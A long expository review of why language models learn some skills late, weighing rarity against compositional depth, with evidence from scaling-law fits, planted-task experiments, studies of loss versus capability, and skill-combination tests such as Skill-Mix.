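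Noise makes up a growing share of the loss as models improve. If the irreducible loss is 1.69 nats, as Hoffmann and colleagues estimate, noise accounts for about 85% of the loss of a model at 2.00 nats. The argument is more plausible if it applies only to the remaining 15%, but that part still includes every fact the model has not yet memorized.

Branwen partly answers the problem of memorization. A network can store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space a general method of addition would take up, so at first it memorizes. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorize, and with enough training the general method predicts them better. This answer works wherever a short rule generates many cases. No rule generates the names of witnesses to car accidents, so a network of any size can do no better than memorize them.

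The essay allows for this in its discussion of human decisions. A learner can master a very common type of problem separately, while a very rare type may provide too few examples to do anything except memorize the answer. Flexible thinking helps most with the problems in between, which resemble each other but not too closely. On this account, the deepest learning might come from moderately common skills, and the very last bits could consist largely of memorized facts.

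If much of a model's remaining loss came from tokens that take several steps of reasoning to predict, letting the model write out those steps first should reduce the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that this kind of reasoning, known as chain of thought, does not reduce a model's perplexity. That result would be expected if the remaining loss came mostly from facts and noise. It is weak evidence, though, because developers train models' reasoning to reach correct answers rather than to give good probabilities for ordinary text.

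### Doubts in the essay itself

The argument had never fully convinced Branwen, who compares it to a magic trick. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but training might never produce one. Computer scientists know of algorithms that could solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might similarly require more text than exists, far larger networks or a different design. A network might also keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts, without ever learning to think abstractly.

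GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that the approach works. The model can pick up tasks from a few examples, which a store of facts could not explain, so this ability is evidence against the last of these doubts. But this success does not show how much of the model's improvement in loss came from facts rather than more general abilities.

The essay also overstates that improvement. It gives losses of 3.3 for GPT-2 and 1.73 for GPT-3 and concludes that the loss halved. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits, and the GPT-3 figure comes from a formula that gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. If anything, the correction helps the argument, because a smaller improvement in prediction accompanied the new abilities.

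### Whether human-level prediction implies human understanding

The figure of 0.7 bits per character for people is uncertain. It lies near the bottom of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Branwen concedes in a footnote that the figures for people and models are hard to compare. One of them, a human perplexity of 12 per word, came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded, rather than predicting text. The researchers then extrapolated far beyond the weak models they had tested.

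Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) criticize that estimate and measure human prediction directly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people guessed each token in random passages of web text before seeing the right one. They made 18,530 guesses, with a mean accuracy of 29%. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

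Language models give probabilities instead of single guesses, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. They showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the original. People did worse than that model. This estimate is less reliable than the guessing game, because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. The guessing game may also have put people at a disadvantage. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in that game shrank a lot, perhaps because people struggled with word fragments or because this excluded many rare names.

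Even so, people write much more coherently than GPT-2, so a model can predict web text better than people do without understanding it as well. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones. A predictor also benefits from very broad knowledge and from patterns that don't affect whether a text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that good predictors may still plan poorly.

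Models have also reached Branwen's own figure. Branwen expected that a model with a loss below 0.7 bits per character could replace people in any writing job. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla scored 0.667 bits per byte on a collection of web pages, and nearly every character in ordinary English text is one byte. Chinchilla could not replace people in every writing job, although the comparison is rough because the web pages differ from the texts that people had guessed.

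The essay's wording could avoid this objection, since it requires a model to predict *every* string as well as a person would. Meeting that condition may well imply understanding, but average loss can't show that a model meets it. Suppose that, in a text of 1,000 tokens, a model's loss is 1 nat lower than a person's on each of 50 names, 2 nats higher on each of 5 tokens that need reasoning, and the same on the rest. The model's average loss is then 0.04 nats lower than the person's, even though it is worse at reasoning.

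### How a small gain can decide whether an argument holds together

The argument requires only that some of the last bits consist of reasoning, and that a small gain in reasoning can decide whether a long piece of work succeeds. It is weaker if it also claims that the last bits consist mainly of reasoning.

Suppose a character in a novel survives an accident, and a sentence much later depends on whether the character is alive. A model that fails to track this gives the right word a probability of 10%, while a model that tracks it gives 90%. The difference is 3.2 bits, or about 0.00008 bits per character when averaged over a chapter of 40,000 characters, which would be too small to notice in a loss curve. But if the models were writing the chapter themselves, the first would make an error at that point nine times in ten and the second only one time in ten. Errors matter even more in a mathematical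 proof, where one false step can make everything after it worthless.

OpenAI's published losses may be an example of this. According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across the three models, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 equally likely options per token to about 2.1. Reinforcement learning also improved greatly over the same years, so better prediction can't explain all of the progress in mathematics.

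But learning one more surname could lower a model's loss by the same 0.00008 bits per character. Average loss is therefore useful for forecasting abilities only if reasoning tends to improve along with everything else.

### How well average loss predicts abilities

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. The main experiment followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of training. At the same loss, these models had about the same scores, regardless of size. Smaller models trained on less text showed much the same relationship between loss and score. These results suggest that Branwen's description of how one model improves during training can also apply to differences between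 small and large models.

Scores on eight of the tests, including trivia questions, reading comprehension and everyday common sense, improved steadily from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. Two of these four were collections of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two were the same school mathematics problems in each language. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the delay. One of the reading tests had a similar multiple-choice format to the exams, but scores on it rose from the start.

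This is some of the better evidence for Branwen's view. Answering a trivia question usually takes one fact, which may be rare, while solving a mathematics problem takes several correct steps. The models began improving at trivia well before they could solve any of the mathematics problems, so the delay in mathematics appears to be due more to difficulty than to rarity. The exam questions are less informative because they require broad knowledge as well as reasoning. The improvement in mathematics may also have been abrupt partly because the scoring gave no credit for partly correct work. Du and colleagues tried other scoring methods only on the exams, where the threshold remained.

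Equal loss implied equal ability in these experiments partly because the models had the same training text, vocabulary and design. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a single curve related loss to test results across model sizes and several ways of making a limited amount of text go further. For the harder tests, however, it measured the model's loss on the correct answer, not whether the model could produce that answer. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) found that the relationship did not hold between models that read text in different units. A model with a billion parameters that read ordinary tokens did better on tests than similar models that read bytes, even though its loss per byte was higher.

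In Ivanov's analysis of 19 reasoning models from different companies, average pretraining loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in an index of general capability. The result was similar whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. Kaplan considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Later training can make a model more capable than another that has a lower loss. According to Kaplan's figures in oaoage, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with o3's 149. In 2026, the losses of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but two indices of general capability showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a tentative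 suggestion from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long tasks.

The average loss also discards information that helps predict abilities. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast how a language model's test scores will change during training. The network uses the scores from the first fifth of the training run and the probability the model assigned to each of 256,000 words of text. Its mean error over 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though it used the true average loss at the point being forecast.

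Much of this advantage comes from the early test scores. Hu and colleagues also trained versions of their network that received only the early scores, or the early scores and the average loss, to isolate the effect of the token-level losses. The table shows the mean errors in percentage points for four of the tests.

| Test | S-shaped curve fitted to average loss | Early scores only | Early scores and average loss | Early scores and token-level losses |
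|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Adding token-level losses to early scores nearly halved the forecasting error on HellaSwag and PIQA, while adding the average loss made the forecasts worse. Neither made much difference on MMLU, the English-language exam for which Du and colleagues found a threshold. This may be because most of the language models had a billion parameters or fewer and barely beat chance on it. Token-level losses have therefore proved most useful for predicting everyday common sense, and there is less evidence that they can predict the difficult abilities that Branwen expected from the last bits.

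## Tasks planted in training data at chosen frequencies

In ordinary text, researchers can rarely tell how often a skill improves prediction, or whether a model learned it late because it is rare or because it is hard. They can partly avoid this problem by inventing a task, planting it in the training data at a chosen frequency and training models of several sizes. Huang and colleagues did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), after working out what to expect in a much simpler network.

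### A loss that a smaller model cannot reach

The analysis starts from the loss formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The middle term is how far even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of an ideal predictor. More data shrinks the last term towards zero but not the middle one. A small model's loss therefore can't fall below E + A/N^α, while a large enough model can get below that level with a finite amount of text.

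In the corrected fit from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss 0.157 nats above the irreducible loss. A model with 7 billion parameters would stay at least 0.182 nats above it, however much text it was trained on. If the larger model splits its compute optimally between parameters and data, its data term is about 0.95 times its parameter term, so a smaller model can match its loss only with at least a seventh as many parameters.

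"However much text" is an extrapolation, since the fit comes from runs of limited length. The argument also concerns only the average loss, which doesn't show whether the smaller model lacks particular skills. To find out, Huang and colleagues needed a setting where they could observe each skill separately.

### Features learned in order of utility

The simple network learns 32 tasks at once. Each example consists of 1,024 numbers and a label for its task. The network has to compress the numbers into N values, one per neuron, and compute the answer from those. Each task depends on several features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature.

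The utility of a feature is

u = π · λ

where π is the share of training examples that belong to the task, and λ is the feature's share of the task, meaning how much of the variation in its answers the feature explains. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible network with N neurons represents the N features with the highest utility. Because the features don't overlap, each neuron can remove one feature's utility from the average loss, and the loss that remains is the sum of the utilities left out.

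Suppose one task makes up 45% of the data and depends equally on nine features, so each feature has a utility of 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.05. A second task makes up only 5% of the data but depends on a single feature, which also has a utility of 0.05. A network with one spare neuron would gain as much from learning the whole rare task as from learning a ninth of the common one. If the common task's share fell to 44%, each of its features would have a utility slightly below 0.05, and the network would learn the rare task first, even though the common task appears almost nine times as often.

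In this model, making a task nine times rarer lowers the utility of its features by the same factor as spreading it over nine times as many features. A feature that only a wide network learns could therefore belong to a rare, simple task or a common, complex one.

Complexity here means the number of separate features, not compositional depth. A network that has three of the nine features gets a third of the benefit. The theorem does not cover tasks like writing a proof, where getting a third of the steps right may bring no benefit.

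In the main experiments, all tasks were equally complex. The most common made up about 62% of the examples and the rarest about 0.06%. The loss on each task at each width closely matched the theorem's predictions. When every task had only one feature, utility depended on frequency alone, as in Michaud and colleagues' sparse parity experiment. A network with N neurons then learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. Extending training from 100,000 steps to a million did not improve a narrow network's performance on the tasks it had not learned.

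Huang and colleagues then varied complexity, so that capturing 90% of a task took between 2 and 12 features. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility did. In these runs, the most common task was always the simplest and the rarest always the most complex, so the experiment never compared a common, complex task with a rare, simple one. The exchange in the worked example follows from the theorem, but these runs did not test it directly.

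### How common tasks erase progress on rare ones

The theorem describes the best network of a given width but not how training produces it. The explanation Huang and colleagues propose is gradient interference:

1. Each batch of examples changes the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on that batch.
2. As long as the network makes large errors on common tasks, those tasks cause strong changes in nearly every batch.
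3. A rare example moves some neurons slightly towards the feature it needs.
4. In a narrow network, the common tasks pull those neurons back before the next rare example arrives, so learning starts again from almost nothing.
5. A wide network has enough neurons to learn the common tasks almost completely. Their pull weakens, and progress on the rare task accumulates.

The mathematical basis for the last step is that, in the simple network, the pull from common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of the error that remains on them.

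In a calculation for a single neuron, updates from a common task can erase progress on a rare one. After a small step towards the rare task, G updates from the common task leave about e^(−2ηG) of that step, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With η = 0.01, 82% of the step remains after 10 updates and 14% after 100.

To test the mechanism, the researchers withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. This changed the gap between rare examples but not their total number. Longer gaps reduced learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks. Utility can't explain this result, because a task's utility depends on its frequency, not on when its examples arrive.

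Research on forgetting supports the idea that spare capacity protects what a model has learned. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes to the same loss on English text and then trained them on Spanish. The larger models forgot less English. In a similar experiment with mathematical text, size affected forgetting much less than penalizing changes in the model's predictions on samples of the original text did. Scale is therefore only one way to reduce forgetting. However, these models learned one kind of text after another, whereas Huang and colleagues mixed rare and common tasks together in training.

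### Two invented tasks in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues next trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection. The models used OLMo, a design with public training code. The researchers picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99.

In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label token that indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. One planted example was "address analyze pony", where "pony" stands for "true". In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. For example, if the first two values are 70 and 45, the third is 15.

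Each task has 10,000 possible pairs of tokens, and the training data contained only half of them. A model that only memorized its examples would fail on the other half. The frequency of the planted examples ranged from 7.8×10⁻³ to 2.4×10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared in every ten batches of about 4 million tokens each, so a full run contained about 5,000 examples, or roughly one for each training pair.

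Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and also solved pairs they had never seen. On modular addition, only the larger models with more frequent examples went through grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. Branwen described memorization as something a network does until a general method predicts better. In Huang and colleagues' account, memorization is also a step towards the general method, because a network has to retain traces of individual examples long enough to combine them.

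The models learned the more frequent tasks first. The researchers checked this against two skills that ordinary text already teaches, adding numbers below 100 and predicting a larger number after the words "it has increased from". Gaps between examples mattered here too, since planting 100 examples every 100 batches led to worse results than planting one in every batch, although the total was the same.

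These runs also show where average loss stops predicting abilities. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had about the same test scores, regardless of size. Huang and colleagues found much the same for planted frequencies between 2.4×10⁻⁶ and 2.4×10⁻⁵. But at 2.4×10⁻⁷, or about one example per batch, larger models did better on the planted task than smaller ones with the same loss on general web text. The smaller models at first matched the larger ones at the same loss, then stopped improving, each at a different level.

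At that frequency, larger models also did better for the same amount of training compute, so their advantage did not come only from using more compute on the same text.

### Signs of interference inside the models

Huang and colleagues looked for the features each task requires, because a correct answer does not show how a model found it. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the model's internal activity that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. Replacing a token's position along this direction with another token's changed the answer in the expected way 96% of the time. For modular addition, they looked for Fourier modes, periodic patterns that arrange numbers around a circle like the hours on a clock face. Larger models, and models that saw examples of a task more often, developed both sets of features sooner and more fully.

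The researchers then measured interference directly, planting 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They calculated the direction in which a set of neurons important to the task would have to change for the model to improve at it, and compared this with the direction in which each batch would change them. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

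The similarity between the task's direction and the changes due to ordinary text was 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model. When the planted examples were present, the large model's total change pointed slightly but consistently towards the task, with a similarity of 0.08. The small model's similarity varied widely from batch to batch, even when they were present.

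The average of 0.10 does not by itself show harm, since a change in the right direction would help the task. The size of the swings is better evidence, as is the separate finding that smaller models lost more of their improvement between plantings. Part of the contrast also follows from size alone, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. That fits the theory that large models have more room, but it does not specifically show that their common tasks had become quiet. The measurements covered only the comparison task, in selected neurons of three models.

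The language experiments also provide much less evidence about difficulty than about rarity. Huang and colleagues varied complexity systematically only in the simple network, because they considered the complexity of a language task too hard to define. When they compared features across model sizes, they used a frequency of 2.4×10⁻⁶ for the comparison task and one more than 3,000 times higher for modular addition. Judging by these settings, addition probably needs many more examples, but two tasks are too few to form a scale of difficulty.

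The experiments included no models above 4 billion parameters and none trained for unusually long relative to their size. The paper also presents interference as only part of the explanation, since a larger network can represent more solutions and may learn more from each example.

### Biographies, slopes and the sizes of countries

An earlier experiment with planted data relates model size to rarity more precisely. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into web text. They treat a model as having limited storage, which it fills with whatever reduces the average loss most. A fact is therefore worth storing only if it is common enough to reduce the loss more than other text would in the same space.

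If the loss on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, the reduction in loss from a little more capacity falls in proportion to M^(−(α+1)). The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall at the same rate. The quantization model predicts the same relationship between network size and the rarity of the last skill learned.

Gu and colleagues estimated α separately from the loss on web text, which predicted an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, so a model with ten times the parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19. This is good evidence that larger models learn rarer facts when the facts are equally difficult, as these were.

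Longer training did little to make up for a model's small size. In one run, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The biographies made up a fifth of the training data, but there were 320,000 of them, so each one was rare compared with the patterns in the web text. The researchers found similar thresholds when they planted problems about the slope of a line through two points, so the effect is not limited to stored facts.

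Gu and colleagues also found a frequency threshold for planted biographies in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models is observational. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They first planted such comparisons in the training data of a model with 163 million parameters. It learned to compare countries by area when the planted text made up 0.1% of the data, but not at 0.01%. Before learning the task, the model tended to choose the country it had seen more often, and later the one in a particular position in the question.

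The researchers then examined OLMo-2 models trained on text with no planted tasks. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to do more than choose by position. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to compare areas after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

This extends the pattern to larger models but does not separate rarity from difficulty. To compare the areas of two countries, a model has to know both areas and work out which is greater. The smaller models could have failed at either step, and nobody controlled how often the training text contained useful examples.

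### Raising the frequency instead of the size

Huang and colleagues remark that making a task more frequent might teach it more efficiently than making the model larger. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* presents this as a practical alternative to scaling. For a single known task, the difference in compute can be enormous. Going from one comparison example per batch to ten adds 36 tokens to a batch of about 4 million, while moving from the 300-million-parameter model to the 1-billion-parameter one more than triples the compute for the same text. At the higher frequency, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve.

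Gu and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia biographies and a 410-million-parameter model. They added short versions of the biographies with only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%. Each fact then appeared about three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

Removing some training material can also help a model learn, because the rest then appears more often. In an experiment with 1.28 million invented biographies, keeping 56% of them raised the model's accuracy on the full set from near zero to about 40%. Keeping 62.5% left each biography too rare, and accuracy stayed near zero. Increasing the share of biographical text to 30% without removing any biographies also left accuracy near zero, and it lowered the model's average score on general tests by about 2 percentage points.

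That loss on general tests suggests the main drawback, which is that making one task more common makes others rarer, because the frequencies of all tasks have to add up to 100%. In the simple network, a task that moves up the ranking pushes another feature out. Developers face the same trade-off across whole subjects when they curate training data.

Developers also have to know which skill is missing and be able to produce examples of it. This is easy for modular addition, but much harder for a kind of reasoning that nobody has identified. Increasing model size lowers the frequency threshold for all the rare skills in the training text at once, including those no developer thought to add.

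## Skills that are built from other skills

The planted-task experiments mainly varied how often a task appeared in the training data. A model may also learn a skill late because of the skill's compositional depth, which is the number of steps or simpler skills it involves. The model may know every step but make too many mistakes to complete them all, or it may be unable to learn the whole skill until it has learned the parts.

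### How small errors add up

If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Like the earlier 1,000-step example, these figures assume that errors are independent and never corrected.

| Reliability of each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
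|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps a model can complete with the same chance of success. A researcher who tested only a 100-step task would see almost no progress until each step was 95% reliable, and then a rapid rise in the success rate. The model would appear to have gained a new ability, although it had only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

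Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears abruptly at a larger size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method usually creates the jump. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising the accuracy per digit from 90% to 99% takes the score from 35% to 90%. Counting correct digits instead would show a small, steady improvement.

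One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A payment does not arrive if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. Partial scores can help predict the jump, but only if a forecaster already knows the steps and can measure them. Another reply is that some jumps remain even with partial credit. For example, the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exam questions persisted under other scoring methods.

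*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers trained language models from scratch on ten tasks, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a graph. They measured the loss on the answer, which falls as the model gives the right tokens a higher probability. On six of the tasks, the lowest loss at each level of training compute fell slowly or not at all at first, then dropped steeply as compute increased. On four of these, including addition, it stayed roughly constant until it fell to almost zero.

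The models were learning during the plateau. Naidu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read intermediate results from the models' internal activity, and found that models adding binary numbers were already computing some of the carries before the loss dropped. When they erased the carry from a fully trained model, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference.

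When the task was to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, the plateau also depended on length, appearing for longer lists but not for lists of 8 numbers. These results show that a jump can be real and that the progress leading up to it may not appear in the loss. But each model learned only one task, so the results do not show how many of the emergent abilities reported in large language models are real.

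### Learning the parts first

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adapts the sparse parity task from the original quantization experiments to include skills that depend on each other. In each subtask, the model still has to determine whether a fixed set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, but several subtasks can now be active at once, and the answer then depends on all their bits together. The main experiment used four simple subtasks with four bits each and a composite task that combined all 16 bits, with all five tasks equally common.

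The networks learned the simple subtasks first. Of 40 networks, 27 then learned the composite task within 2 billion training examples, typically within 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though it now made up all of the training data instead of a fifth. This suggests that frequency alone doesn't determine what a network learns.

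Parity is an extreme case because finding only some of the bits doesn't help. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance, since the last bit reverses the answer half the time. In the simple network behind the utility theorem, by contrast, each feature of a task added its own benefit. Once a network can compute the four simple parities, it only has to combine four values instead of finding 16 bits among 64. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task more often than networks with one (27 of 40 against 19) and much faster. This fits the idea that the first layer computes the parts and the second combines them.

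Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know whether real skills depend on each other so strongly. They point out that self-driving cars, for example, do not first have to learn from a broad collection of text.

### The domino effect

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern called the domino effect, in which one skill starts to improve rapidly just as another is complete. This can happen even between unrelated skills. In one experiment, a network learned two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long as its frequency might suggest.

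Liu and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Widely used optimizers rescale each change so that its size depends less on the size of the gradient. At first the common task determines the direction of nearly every change. Once the network has learned the common task, the rare task determines the direction and benefits from changes that are almost as large as before.

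In the researchers' domino model, an extreme case of this, a network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. The network still learns more frequent skills first, but the data exponent becomes α, the same as the parameter exponent, instead of the α/(α+1) of the basic quantization model. This fits Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents better, since those are nearly equal. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on many parity tasks, the exponents for the best optimizer settings tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

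### Holding frequency fixed

A domino effect can also occur because one skill depends on another. Liu and colleagues tested this with three tasks that were equally common, because their network did all three on every 32-bit input. The first task was to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the second the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the third the parity of all four.

The network began to improve on the third task only after it had finished learning the first two. This alone does not prove that the third task depended on the others, because four bits are harder than two however a network learns them. To test this, the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8. The new task was equally common and also involved four bits, but the network was not learning its parts separately, and the task took much longer to learn. Depth can therefore delay a skill even when frequency is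 the same, and learning the parts can shorten the delay.

Minniti and colleagues instead kept the tasks the same and varied how often each appeared. Each "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with a new parity. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they appeared five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parents. A network trained on a skill often enough may therefore learn it directly, even if people would describe that skill as built from others.

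These results fit Minniti and colleagues' theory that learning time depends on the ratio of difficulty to frequency. But all of these experiments followed small networks during training, so they do not show that a larger language model learns deeper skills than a smaller one.

### The order of learning in language models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* looked for the same pattern in language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, during their first trillion tokens of training. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and made 38 composite tasks by chaining them. One composite task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned once a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

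The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, even though their training data differed. They first learned to copy text, then to make simple changes to words and find facts stated in a passage, and they learned multi-step arithmetic late. They learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. The order was substantially less similar between models when the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set share of its own best score, which a weak model can do without being good at the task.

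An explanation based on depth would predict this order, but rarity could also explain it. "RUNNING" is rarer in text than "running", and nobody controlled how often the training data required each task.

Learning the parts also did not fully explain when a model learned to combine them. The researchers predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks that produced similar internal activity. When they used only simple tasks to make the prediction, the average error grew in every model, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that composite tasks have something in common that their parts lack.

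### Combining skills that a model already has

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to explain how a model could learn to combine skills without seeing examples of each combination. They treat text as many passages, each requiring k skills drawn at random from a long list. They define a model's competence on a skill as its success rate on multiple-choice questions about passages that require it, and assume that errors on these questions track the reducible loss.

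Suppose that a larger model has half the reducible loss of a smaller one. The argument is then:

1. Join the passages in random pairs, and count a pair as failed if the model makes a mistake on either passage.
2. The larger model makes half as many mistakes but has twice as many chances to make one, so it fails on pairs no more often than the smaller model fails on single passages.
3. Each pair requires 2k random skills, which can be regrouped as k random pairs of skills.
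4. The theory's guarantee for the smaller model on single skills therefore applies to the larger model on pairs of skills.

Halving the errors doubles the number of skills a model can use at once, much as it doubles the number of steps a model can complete in a long task. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or about 100 times the training compute, roughly halve the reducible loss. A model that is good at single skills would then become about as good at pairs, and after another such increase, at combinations of four. These are lower bounds, so the actual gains could be larger.

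Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills. If training on 10 billion tokens makes a model good at single skills, a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most combinations of eight. There are about 10^32 of these, so the model can't have seen most of them. The basic quantization model does not allow for this, because in that model a network needs examples of each quantum to learn it. Frequency still matters in Arora and Goyal's theory, but only the frequency of the individual skills, and models tend to learn combinations of common skills sooner.

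The theory's weakest assumption is that text mixes skills at random. Legal reasoning occurs far more often with formal vocabulary than with nursery rhymes. A model could also be good at most combinations while failing at the few that someone needs. The theory does not explain how a model combines skills, and it applies only to text like the training data.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor and particular forms of argument, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model has to write a few sentences that illustrate k random skills while staying on a random topic, and another model grades the result. The task gets harder as k increases, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to combine four skills.

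GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills, while three were already too many for most of the models. There are about 79 million ways to choose five of the 101 skills, or nearly 8 billion with the choice of topic. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training data. When they removed 17 skills that are common on the web, the test became much harder for most models, so the rarity of the skills affects difficulty even when their number stays the same.

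Later results show that being good at the component skills isn't enough to combine them. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on short texts by GPT-4. The table shows how often it succeeded with skills that never appeared in combination in those texts.

| Texts used for fine-tuning | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
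|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% |
| One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% |
| One, two or three skills each | 96% | 78% | 37% |

If success with each skill were independent, a model that succeeds 87% of the time with one skill would succeed 66% of the time with three. The actual figure was 5%. Part of the gap arises because the model had to fit three skills into two sentences. But practice with combinations helped much more than practice with single skills. It even helped the model combine reasoning and common-sense skills, although the training texts combined only literary or rhetorical ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a more general ability to combine skills.

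Training on fewer than 14,000 texts produced this improvement without making the model larger. A smaller model's failure to combine certain skills is therefore weak evidence that combining them requires a larger model.

### Why deep skills are usually rare as well

Skill-Mix does not settle whether combinations of skills are difficult because they are deep or because they are rare, since even common skills rarely occur all together. If each of five skills occurs independently in one passage in 100, all five occur together in one passage in 10 billion. Each added skill makes the combination deeper and 100 times rarer. If a larger model can combine five skills and a smaller one only three, rarity could explain the difference if each combination is treated as a separate, very rare skill, but so could the number of skills being combined.

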